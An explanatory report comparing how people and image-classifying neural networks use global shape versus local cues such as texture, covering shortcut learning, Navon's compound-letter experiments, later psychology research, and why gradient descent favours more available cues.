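# Global Structure and Local Cues: How Human and Network Perception Differ, and Whether It Makes Networks Learn the Wrong Concepts

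## How a network can learn a different concept from the one people meant

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "teapot", to a picture. For more than a decade the best classifiers have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) set automatically from examples. These networks match or beat people on standard tests, but giving the same label as a person does not show that a network recognised the object in the same way. People tend to recognise an object by its global structure, meaning its overall form and the arrangement of its parts. Many networks can succeed with local cues, which are pieces of information in a small region of the image, such as a patch of fur, a colour or a short edge. The most studied local cue is texture, a repeating surface pattern that stays recognisable when the image is cut into pieces.

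When a cat's outline always appears with a cat's fur, nobody can tell from a network's answers whether it learned to recognize the outline or the fur. The difference shows only on images that have one without the other.

### Training a classifier

Developers start from a collection of images that people have labelled, usually ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. The network turns each image into a score for every class. A loss function measures the gap between those scores and the human label as a single number, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that number. After many passes through the collection, the network labels most of it correctly. The developers then check its accuracy on a test set of images that come from the same source but were not used in training.

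This procedure doesn't require the network to learn anything about outlines, whiskers or animals. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) explains that a discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, and so learns only the representations that help it get labels right. A generative model, which learns the joint probability p(x,y), would also have to capture what the images themselves look like. The classifier can use any feature that separates the classes in the training collection.

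### What the two main kinds of network do with an image

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, the filters, across the image and applies the same filter at every position. A first-layer filter might respond to a short vertical edge. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's output, and so on upwards, so that each unit in a higher layer draws on a larger piece of the picture. That piece is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width for a simple stack of L layers:

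$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here k is the width of a layer's filter and s is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. With a stride of 2, the same three layers give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels.

These widths somewhat overstate how much of the image influences a unit. A pixel in the middle of the receptive field can affect the unit along many paths, but a pixel at the edge can do so along very few. As a result, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the bell curve widens only with the square root of that number. For example,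 with 20 layers of 3×3 filters with equal weights and a stride of 1, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but the curve has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along each axis comes from the middle 15 pixels. In real networks, larger strides and training widen the effective field, while connections that skip layers narrow it.

The top layers of a deep CNN can still cover the whole image, so the network could learn to relate distant parts. But this coverage doesn't show that it does, because a network that only added up the outputs of many small pattern detectors would cover the whole image too.

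*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for its position, and passes the lists through layers of self-attention, in which every patch receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. Opposite corners of the image can therefore interact in the first layer. But the position codes start out with no information about how the patches lie in two dimensions, so the network has to learn all such relations from data. As a result, the paper's ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or beat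 the CNNs. A ViT has easier access to global structure than a CNN, but its design doesn't force it to use that structure.

### Two rules with the same perfect score

When a test set comes from the same source as the training set, its images are new, but they share the source's patterns in who took the photographs, where, and of what. It therefore doesn't test how a model handles a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it meets in use. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes give the example of a cats-versus-dogs classifier and a place where people photograph dogs mostly outdoors. The slides for *Lecture 16* (2022) of CS 182, a deep learning course, point out that shifts like this are everywhere and often do no harm. Whether one does harm depends on the rule the model has learned.

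Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images, half of cats and half of elephants. Every cat has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and bare wrinkled skin. A rule that labels the images by shape and a rule that labels them by texture both get all 1,000 right. The developer then gathers 1,000 new images. In 300 of them, shape and texture indicate different animals, as with plush toy elephants or hairless cats with wrinkled grey skin. People intend the words "cat" and "elephant" to follow shape.

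| Rule | Training set (1,000) | New set, cues agree (700) | New set, cues disagree (300) | New set, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| By texture | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Both rules give the same answer to every image in the first set, so no score on that set can distinguish them. Accuracy, per-class accuracy and the confusion matrix are all identical. More images of the same kind would not help. The observed labels are equally likely under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds between "the network learned shape" and "the network learned texture".

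On the new set, the score does indicate how often a network followed texture rather than shape. Shape and texture conflict in 30% of the images, so a network that scored 85% and made no other mistakes would have followed texture in half of the conflicts. The scores also depend on which concept people meant. For a customs inspector who needed to sort fur from hide, the texture rule would be correct and the shape rule would score 70%.

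Assuming that the cues always agree is a simplification, but allowing a few conflicts changes little. If one training image in 1,000 showed a conflict, the texture rule would still score 99.9%, and most developers would attribute the other 0.1% to bad labels.

Concept misgeneralization is this report's name for the bottom row of the table, where a model sorts training-like cases as people intended but sorts new cases by a different rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, which make some rules easier to learn than others, and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Goal misgeneralization itself concerns systems that act. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines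 it as a system competently advancing an unintended goal in new conditions. The "mis" in both terms is relative to people's intentions, since the texture rule is a consistent generalization from the 1,000 images.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran something close to this thought experiment on real networks. They made artificial images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and built training sets in which two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much easier to read out of the network than the other, and it was the one that had been easier to read out before training. Colour was easier to read out than shape, and shape was easier than texture. So texture has no automatic advantage over shape, though this experiment used simple drawings and doesn't show whether the same ranking holds for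 photographs.

### Shortcuts

The standard term for a rule like the texture rule is "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current meaning, which is a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from other rules that fit the training data. Some of these rules fail even on new images from the same source, because the network has only memorised its training images. Shortcuts work on those new images but, unlike the intended rule, fail when conditions change.

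Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A simple three-layer network, in which every unit sees the whole image, learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing once the objects were moved. Architecture rules out some shortcuts but not others. A convolutional network could not have learned to use location here, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

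The pattern can be less obvious outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognize cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. These networks did generalize, but in ways nobody had intended.

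Before the term "shortcut" came into use, researchers had already written about dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that the field still uses competing terms. Here, a shortcut is the rule a network learns, and concept misgeneralization is what people observe when conditions change and reveal that rule.

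Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that more data would solve the problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that inputs which trigger such errors will persist as models and datasets grow, and cites an insect recogniser that had learned to detect foliage. The cats and elephants suggest that extra images help to the extent that they include cases where the cues conflict. Even a hundred million more photographs of furry cats would not provide such cases.

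### Detecting a cue, preferring it and needing it

The phrase "the network relies on texture" can mean that the network detects texture, prefers it, or needs it, and much of the dispute over the evidence comes from confusing these meanings. A network detects a cue if its internal activity carries information about that cue. It prefers a cue if its answer follows that cue when two cues conflict. It needs a cue if it gets ordinary images wrong when the cue is removed.

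A toy network shows how detecting a cue, preferring it and needing it can differ. Let s be +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, let t be the same for texture, and let the network answer "cat" whenever s + 2t is above zero. It detects both cues but prefers texture, which has twice the weight and decides the answer whenever the two conflict. It needs neither cue, because when one is erased (set to 0), the other still gives the right answer on every ordinary image. If a network with the same weighting has to tell grey cats from grey rabbits, whose fur looks alike, texture doesn't help, and without shape the network can only guess. This network still prefers texture but needs shape, because need depends on the images as well as on the network.

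Real networks show such gaps. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012, on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. AlexNet classified 16.4% of them by shape and 41.8% by texture. Yet the researchers could extract more shape information from the later layers of CNNs trained on ImageNet than the networks' answers reflected. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier studies had looked only at the final answer, and found that CNNs encode shape largely in their last few layers.

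Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks depend on each cue by removing one at a time and recording how much accuracy fell. For example, they shuffled patches to destroy shape or smoothed the image to weaken texture. They argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is conspicuous rather than because the network depends on it in ordinary images. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, agree that conflict tests and removal tests measure different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. They add that a large fall in accuracy may mean that the network depended heavily on the cue, or only that shuffling damaged more of the image than smoothing did.

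### Four claims

The case for linking human perception to concept misgeneralization rests on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People favour global structure over local cues. This is a claim about human psychology, and experiments on people have to settle it.
2. Image networks favour local cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), an earlier paper by Geirhos and others, made this the common view. "Favour" could mean prefer or need, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the other.
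3. This difference causes concept misgeneralization. A network might lean on texture and still fail on new images for some unrelated reason, such as unfamiliar lighting or an odd camera angle. It might also lean on texture and come to no harm, if the shift leaves texture and class tied together.
4. Making networks more human-like reduces the problem. The 2018 paper reported that networks with a stronger leaning towards shape also coped better with many image distortions. That is a correlation between two effects of the same training, and the training could have produced the second without the help of the first.

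## What compound-letter experiments show about human perception

The best-known evidence that people favour global structure comes from the experiments in *Forest Before Trees* (Navon, 1977), in which people saw compound letters. These are large letters made of small ones, such as a big H built from little S's. The large letter is the global level, and the small letters are the local level. A few psychologists had used such figures before, but these experiments made them a standard tool, and many researchers now call them Navon figures.

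Navon wanted to test whether perception begins with the rough layout of a scene and then moves to finer detail, a hypothesis he named global precedence. In his words, "a scene is decomposed rather than built up". Someone looking at a drawing of a crescent and a star would first register a blob somewhere in the frame, then two blobs side by side, and only then a crescent and a star.

Earlier experiments had seemed to support this idea, but their wholes and parts differed in too many ways. In one of his own, people glimpsed a clock with Greek letters for numerals and sleeved arms for hands. Everyone recognised the clock, but they did worse than chance on the details. But clocks are familiar and Greek letters on them are unexpected, so people could have guessed the whole from a few fragments. Compound letters avoid this problem because the same letters appear at both levels. Neither level is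 more familiar or complex, and knowing one letter doesn't help anyone guess the other.

### Navon's four experiments

The first experiment only checked the method. Eight students wore headphones and pressed a key to report whether they heard the name of the letter H or S. On half the trials, an ordinary H, an ordinary S or a rectangle flashed on a screen at about the same moment. Although the students' main task was to report the sound, they were slower when the screen showed a different letter from the one they heard. Navon could therefore use this interference to learn which letters people take in without being asked to name them.

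In Experiment 2, the flashed figures were compound letters, shown for 80 milliseconds. The 18 new participants' speed in reporting the sound depended on whether the large letter matched it or conflicted with it. The small letters made no measurable difference. When Navon questioned the participants afterwards, only three had noticed the small letters. The others said the large letters might have been made of dots or blocks.

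Navon also tested whether the small letters were too small to read. He flashed single letters of the same size with nothing around them, and these affected responses about as strongly as full-sized letters did. So people could read letters of that size, but they missed them when the letters formed part of something larger.

This left open whether people could ignore the large letter if they tried. In Experiment 3, which used no sound, 14 students reported the large letter in one half of the session and the small letters in the other. Each figure appeared for 40 milliseconds in an unpredictable corner of the screen, and then a field of dots covered it. The other level could show the same letter, a conflicting letter, or a neutral rectangle. The mean response times were as follows.

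| Students attended to | Neutral | Consistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters | 573 ms | 581 ms | 664 ms |
| Large letter | 462 ms | 471 ms | 477 ms |

Students identified the large letter more than 100 milliseconds faster than the small ones, whatever the other level showed. When they were trying to read the small letters, a conflicting large letter slowed all 14 students, by an average of 83 milliseconds compared with a consistent one. Conflicting small letters slowed their reading of the large letter by only 6 milliseconds, and only eight of the 14 students showed this effect, about as many as chance would produce. Navon concluded that people can attend to the whole without the parts disturbing them, but can't skip the whole to get to the parts.

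Experiment 4 came closest to testing the order of processing, because the 16 students needed both levels to do the task. They judged whether two patterns were the same. Each pattern had nine small squares in three clusters. The squares in each cluster formed a triangle that pointed up, down, left or right, and the three clusters formed a larger triangle that also pointed in one of these directions. When two patterns differed, they differed at only one level. Navon kept the exposures so short that each student would get about 70–80% of the answers right, reasoning that a very brief look would catch perception partway through. When the two patterns appeared one after the other, students detected 88% of the global differences and 72% of the local ones. When the patterns appeared together, students detected 80% and 54%. They did even better with single clusters on their own, so small size again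 didn't explain why they missed more local differences.

### Global advantage is a finding and global precedence is an explanation

*Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm* (Kimchi, 1992) reviews 15 years of follow-up research and distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Global advantage is the finding that people respond faster to the global level or are more distracted by it. Global precedence is the hypothesis that they perceive the global level first. The hypothesis would explain the finding, but so would several other things, because people must see, decide and choose a response before they press a key.

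Miller (1981) gave people a search task in which the large letter was enough to determine the answer, and found that the small letters still strongly affected response times. He suggested that information from both levels arrives at the same time, and that the preference for the global level arises when people decide how to respond. Boer and Keuss (1982) examined how accuracy grew with response time, and likewise found no early lead for the global level. But Hughes and colleagues (1984) found that the size of the global advantage depended on the brightness of the figures, which better fits an effect that begins early in vision. Kimchi leaned towards an early origin but called the evidence inconclusive. Navon had by then allowed that people might process both levels in parallel, with the global level finishing sooner.

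Size may also explain why people respond faster to the large letter. The large letter in a compound figure is always bigger than the small ones, so the experiments can't easily separate the effect of being global from the effect of being big. Navon and Norman (1983) compared each level of a compound figure with a single character as small as the elements. People responded faster to the large figure than to the single character, but no slower to an element inside a figure. This suggests that people simply take in larger things sooner. Shulman and colleagues (1986) connected this to spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate across an image. Coarse variation carries the large letter and fine variation carries the small ones. People looked at one frequency long enough to adapt to it, then did the global or local task. The frequencies that most disrupted the global task were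 coarser than those that most disrupted the local task.

If that fully explains the effect, "forest before trees" means "coarse before fine", which is a weaker claim than Navon's. His control conditions ruled out absolute size, but he acknowledged in 1977 that relative size within a figure remained a possible explanation.

### Where the advantage weakens

Global advantage also depends on how much of the visual field the figure covers. Kinchla and Wolfe (1979) mixed figures of different sizes, from 4.8 to 22.1 degrees. (A fist at arm's length covers roughly 10 degrees, and the compound letters in Navon's experiments covered 3 to 5.) Below about 7 degrees, people found the large letter faster, and above that they found the small letters faster.

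Part of the reason is eccentricity, the distance from the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest. When someone looks at the middle of a very big H, some of the small letters lie at the centre of gaze, while most of the H is off to the sides. Navon and Norman removed this benefit by building C's and O's whose elements all lay along the rim. The global advantage then held even at 17.25 degrees of visual angle.

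Kimchi found the other limits harder to pin down:

- **Spacing.** Martin (1979) found a global advantage with closely packed letters and a local advantage with sparse ones. But a large letter made of a few scattered elements is also a poor example of that letter.
- **Exposure time.** Paquet and Merikle (1984) found one-way interference from the large letter at 10 milliseconds. At 40 and 100 milliseconds each level interfered with the other, although people still identified the large letter faster. Several other teams have found one-way interference at longer exposures too.
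- **Attention.** In Hoffman's experiments (1980), the advantage disappeared when people had to watch both levels at once, but Navon and Norman found no such change. Ward (1982) found that people responded faster to whichever level they had just used on the previous figure.

She concluded that, other things being equal, the advantage appears as long as people can see both levels properly. So the effect is real and repeatable, but other things often aren't equal outside a laboratory, where people walk up to objects, look straight at the part that interests them and keep looking.

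### When small letters become a texture

The discussion so far has treated the small letters as parts of the large one. Kimchi and Palmer (1982) questioned this in *Form and Texture in Hierarchically Constructed Patterns*. Their experiments connect compound letters to the dispute about shape and texture in networks.

In one experiment, 12 people saw a square made of small squares, or a triangle made of small triangles, and chose which of two enlargements looked more like it. One enlargement magnified the whole figure by a factor of 1.6. The other had the same larger outline but was made of more elements, at their original size and spacing. For a square of four elements, people usually chose the magnified figure. For squares of nine or more, they usually chose the one with more elements. The preference changed more gradually for triangles. In later work, Kimchi put the switch at about seven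 elements, give or take two, for adults and for children as young as three.

Their explanation is that a few large elements look like parts of a figure, as legs are parts of a table, while many small elements look like the material it is made of. People stop seeing the small elements as individual shapes and see them together as a texture, with a certain density, regularity and direction. In a second experiment, which fits this account, people had to choose between a pattern with the same outline and one with the same elements. They chose the one with the same elements when there were three or four elements, and the one with the same outline when there were 36. Relative size also contributed, since people judged patterns of a few very small elements the same way as patterns of many.

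Navon's letters contained many small elements. If people saw those elements as texture, his experiments compared a shape with a texture, and the global advantage may be weak evidence about how people perceive wholes and parts. In *Relative Dominance of Holistic and Component Properties in the Perceptual Organization*, Kimchi describes an experiment that supports this concern. She briefly showed people one pattern, then asked whether two further patterns matched each other. People answer faster when the pair resembles what they have just perceived, so she varied the length of the first display to find out what they perceive first. With few-element patterns, people answered faster after displays of 40, 90 and 190 milliseconds when the pair shared the first pattern's elements than when it shared the overall shape, which indicates that they perceived the elements first.

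People don't always put outline ahead of texture either. In the second experiment, changing the outline had also changed how the elements lined up, so Kimchi and Palmer ran a third with squares and rectangles, where they could change the outline without changing the texture. People usually chose the pattern with the same texture, even when its outline was different, except with a rectangle made of 64 elements, where their choices were evenly split. Some described the patterns with the same texture as pieces cut from the same cloth.

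This experiment was close to a cue-conflict test, and people often judged by texture rather than shape. But it involved only 12 people and plain geometric patterns, and a square and a rectangle are not very different shapes. Participants were also asked which patterns looked alike, and they may judge that differently from what an object is. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human vision has a fixed preference for shape across all tasks.

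### Large is not the same as configural

Kimchi's review also distinguishes global properties from configural ones (which she calls "wholistic"), and this distinction matters for later comparisons with networks. A property is global if it belongs to a higher level of the figure, as the roundness of a face does compared with the roundness of an eye. A property is configural if it depends on how the parts relate to each other. Closure is configural because four lines can together enclose a space that none of them could enclose alone. The roundness of a face is global but not configural, because it doesn't depend on where the eyes and mouth are.

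People can tell "()" from "))" more easily than "(" from ")", even though the added bracket is the same in both pairs. Pomerantz and colleagues reported this effect in 1977 and called it configural superiority. The added bracket creates a new property that distinguishes the pairs, since only "()" looks closed.

Kimchi tested how strong such properties are with a square, a diamond, a plus sign and an X. The square and the plus consist of vertical and horizontal lines, while the diamond and the X consist of diagonals. When people see single lines, they find it easy to tell a diagonal from a vertical but hard to tell the two diagonals apart. Square versus diamond and plus versus X were the two hardest comparisons, although square versus diamond should have been easy if people judged the figures by their lines. The figures in each pair have different lines but share a configural property, closure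 in the first pair and crossing lines in the second.

She then built large figures out of small ones and asked people to sort them by closure or by line direction, at either the global or the local level. People were faster at the global level when the local task depended on line direction, but not when it depended on closure. So people pick up relations between parts quickly even in small figures, and larger size doesn't help them do it faster. An experimenter who shows compound letters to a network may therefore be testing its response to size, and needs a different test to find out whether the network uses the arrangement of parts.

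### Who shows the effect

Navon's participants were undergraduates in San Diego. Much larger samples have confirmed that most students show the effect. Gerlach and Poirel (2020), in *Who's got the global advantage?*, tested 337 right-handed psychology students in Denmark. Excluding very small effects, 83% were faster with the large letter, and for 91% the large letter interfered with reading the small ones. The small letters interfered with reading the large one for 37%, an effect Navon hadn't found.

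The same data suggest that Navon's two signs of global precedence are separate. Students who were much faster with the large letter were no more likely than others to suffer interference from it (the correlation was 0.03). People with brain injuries or disorders can also show one sign without the other. *Navon's classical paradigm concerning local and global processing* (Gerlach and Poirel, 2018) describes a patient with integrative agnosia, a difficulty in combining visual details into objects, who was faster with large letters but showed no interference. A woman with lifelong difficulty in recognising faces had normal interference but was faster with the small letters.

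Kimchi's review cites a 1988 study by Ghim and Eimas that found a global advantage in infants of three and four months. Later development isn't a simple progression towards the adult pattern, or at least children don't all follow it at the same pace. *Changes in Cortical Thickness in 6-Year-Old Children Open Their Mind* reports that when six-year-olds matched compound figures over 24 trials, some chose mostly by the small elements and others mostly by the overall shape.

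*Local-global processing bias is not a unitary individual difference in visual processing* (Chamberlain, Van der Hallen and colleagues) cites findings by Caparos and others (2012) that people in remote cultures have a weaker global bias, and that this is associated with less exposure to cities. Much of this research concerns the Himba, a herding people of northern Namibia. *Reduced Distractibility in a Remote Culture* reports that irrelevant visual information distracted Himba participants less than Westerners. That result is about attention, not compound figures, but it raises the possibility that a weak global bias partly reflects an ability to ignore whatever the task doesn't need.

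Other researchers have reported almost the opposite. According to the review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*, several authors found that participants from African cultures tended to treat a complex figure as an undivided whole. When participants in Ecuador and Indonesia had to reproduce a pattern, they kept its overall form but changed the number, size or direction of the shapes inside it. One author called this an inability, but the review objects that the participants may have had no reason to think such details mattered. The same objection applies to any test in which people decide for themselves what counts as a good match.

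In a recent Taiwanese study, *Global Precedence Persists in Dyslexia*, Hung, Wang and Chen (2026) tested Mandarin-speaking teenagers with and without dyslexia and a group of adults who couldn't read Chinese. The figures were large shapes made of small shapes and large Chinese characters made of small characters. All three groups were more accurate at the global level with both kinds of figure. Years of practice reading dense, detailed Chinese characters therefore don't seem to remove the global advantage. Because the groups differed in age as well as language, the experiment can't show whether culture makes the advantage stronger or weaker.

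### Different tests give different answers

Psychologists often describe people as "global" or "local" perceivers, but a person's bias on one test may not predict their bias on another. Chamberlain and colleagues compared a compound-letter test with two embedded-figures tests, in which people look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. They expected people who were good at finding hidden shapes to suffer less interference from large letters, but found almost no such relationship among the 94 students who took all three tests.

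This result is weaker than it looks, because the interference scores were mostly noise. The researchers split each student's trials in half and checked whether the two halves agreed. A reliability of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For interference in response times, the values were 0.09 when students attended to the large letter and −0.07 when they attended to the small ones. The correlation between two tests can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

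$$|r_{xy}| \le \sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

A score with a reliability of 0.09 can correlate at most 0.3 even with a perfect second test, and the other score, whose reliability was negative, measured nothing stable about the students. The correlations would therefore have been low whether or not the trait exists.

Other evidence is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Chamberlain and colleagues also describe a study by Dale and Arnell (2013), in which people's global bias was stable over time on both a letter-matching test and a face-matching test, but the two tests didn't correlate with each other. Milne and Szczerbinski (2009) gave 90 people a long series of local and global tests and found that global bias and skill at finding hidden shapes were separate factors. In the Danish sample, the two compound-letter measures had a correlation of 0.03, although their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.69 would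 have allowed one of up to 0.75. Even the choice of compound-figure test matters, because different designs "capture different bias effects", according to the subtitle of *Understanding Navon* (2026). A score on one such test is therefore a poor basis for saying that a person or a network has a general global bias.

### From letters to objects

Compound letters aren't objects, and the small letters aren't parts of the large one in the way that a handle is part of a cup, so these results may have nothing to do with recognising objects. In their 2018 paper, Gerlach and Poirel gave 116 people a compound-letter test and two tasks with pictures. In one task, participants decided whether a drawing showed a real object or an invented one, such as an animal that was half wolf and half mule. In the other, they decided whether an object was natural or man-made.

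The researchers expected people who quickly pick up overall shape to recognize objects faster, based on a model in which recognition runs in a loop. In this model, the viewer first matches an object's rough outline against memory, which produces a few candidates, and these candidates then guide a closer look at the details. As expected, people with a larger advantage for the large letter tended to be faster at telling real objects from invented ones (a correlation of −0.31) and natural objects from man-made ones (−0.23).

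Squaring these correlations shows that the letter test accounted for about 10% of the differences between people in the first task and 5% in the second. Some of this relationship may come from how the researchers calculated the advantage. They divided each person's time difference between the two levels by the spread of that person's response times, which makes the measure more reliable but also gives higher scores to people who respond steadily. Steady responders tend to be fast, so they could do well on the picture tasks for reasons unrelated to global shape. The connection between compound letters and object recognition is probably real but modest.

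Research on how children learn words bears more directly on what people mean by a category. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. All three groups gave more weight to shape than to size or texture, and this preference grew with age. In young children, it was much stronger when they were extending a name than when they were grouping objects that belonged together. Landau, Smith and Jones concluded that the preference comes from learning language, not from perception in general. That would also help explain why Kimchi and Palmer's participants could go by texture when judging which patterns looked alike, while adults naming cue-conflict photographs mostly go by shape.

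In *Texture-like Representation of Objects in Human Visual Cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) generated images that had the same complex features as a photograph of an object but in a scrambled arrangement. People could easily pick out the real object among the scrambled versions. The researchers couldn't do so using only the recorded responses of brain regions that specialise in categories such as faces and places, or using the internal activity of CNNs trained on ImageNet. The natural arrangement stood out more when they reweighted the brain responses separately for each image, so the regions did contain the information, but not in an obvious form. It seems that a visual system can rely on texture-like features at one stage and still support judgements that depend on global structure. A texture-like representation inside a network therefore doesn't by itself show that the network differs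 from people.

### How much of "global-first" stands

After a brief look at a fairly small figure made of many small elements, most people identify the large shape sooner than the elements and find it hard to ignore. The fact that coarse detail reaches them before fine detail may be enough to explain this. The evidence doesn't establish that people finish perceiving the whole before they start on the parts, and for figures with only a few large parts, Kimchi's results suggest the reverse.

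When comparing people with image classifiers, the rule people use to decide what something is matters more than which cue they perceive fastest. The evidence for a shape rule comes from how children and adults use names. Someone might notice an animal's fur before its outline and still call it a cat only if it had the shape of one. By the standard of the cats and elephants in the previous section, that person would be following the intended rule.

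## Why training favours local cues

Adults who call a hairless animal a cat because of its shape have heard other people use the word for years. A classifier learns only from labelled images. If fur separates the classes in those images as well as outline does, a classifier trained by gradient descent will rely on fur whenever it learns that cue first.

### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a network could perform with local cues alone. They built three versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. By the receptive-field formula given earlier, a 1×1 filter doesn't widen the field, so the top units respond to patches only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. In a 224×224-pixel image,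 the largest of these patches covers about 2% of the area and the smallest less than 0.2%.

They called these networks BagNets, after "bag of words", an old way of classifying documents by counting words and ignoring their order. A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, then computes the patch's score for each class as a weighted sum of those numbers. It then averages each class's scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average. Because an average ignores position, a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

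With 17-pixel patches, the correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of ImageNet test images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained by Hermann and colleagues reached 93.3%, so seeing the whole image added only about six points over 33-pixel patches. This measure is lenient, since five guesses can cover several similar dog breeds, but there are 1,000 classes to choose from.

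The patches with the highest scores show what the BagNets had learned. The networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They identified book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. But much of the evidence came from the edges of objects and animals' eyes and legs. These are local shapes, so a network that relies on local cues doesn't necessarily rely on texture.

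BagNets prove that local cues are sufficient, but not that ordinary networks use them. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet's scores marked as most important, about an eighth of the image, and gave the result to ordinary networks. When they chose the squares with the 17-pixel BagNet, the average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to its leading class fell to 0.26. It fell only to 0.38 when they used the best of four standard methods for finding important regions, even though those methods had access to ResNet-50's internal workings. So the two kinds of network depend on many of the same places. They may still combine information from those places differently, and the deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image than VGG-16, an older CNN.

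### Predictivity and availability

If both local cues and global structure would do, something has to decide between them. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. If a cue z is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the label y is +1 or −1, its predictivity is

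$$\rho = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big)$$

Availability is how easily a network can extract a cue from the input. A cue can be more available because it is larger, stronger or repeated across the image, or because extracting it takes fewer computational steps.

A small example shows how a network can favour a more available cue over a more predictive one. Suppose a network has to tell cats (+1) from elephants (−1). Shape indicates the right animal in 90% of the images and texture in 85%, and their errors are independent. Texture covers most of each animal, so suppose its input is +4 or −4, while the shape input is +1 or −1. The network's score is a weighted sum of the two inputs, and both weights start at zero.

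Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of its input times the remaining error. At the first step, the remaining error is the label, so the average is 1 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8 for shape and 4 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 2.8 for texture. The texture weight grows 3.5 times as fast and multiplies an input four times as large, so texture moves the score 14 times as much as shape. The next steps follow the same rule, here with squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.05.

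| Training step | Effect of shape on the score | Effect of texture on the score | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 85% |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0.59 | 0.37 | 90% |

When the cues conflict, the network follows whichever has the larger effect. Texture gains most of its weight in the first few training steps, and the remaining error then increases the shape weight only about half as fast as before. Shape doesn't overtake texture until step 41, so a network whose training stopped earlier would follow the worse cue.

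This network recovers if training continues, because a weighted sum can always make up for the difference in strength. But networks in practical use aren't weighted sums. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with a core cue of 90% predictivity and a less predictive shortcut cue, then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. Linear networks came close to the best classifier. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the more available cue, and the excess grew with depth. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core cue, they favoured it despite its predictivity of only 85%.

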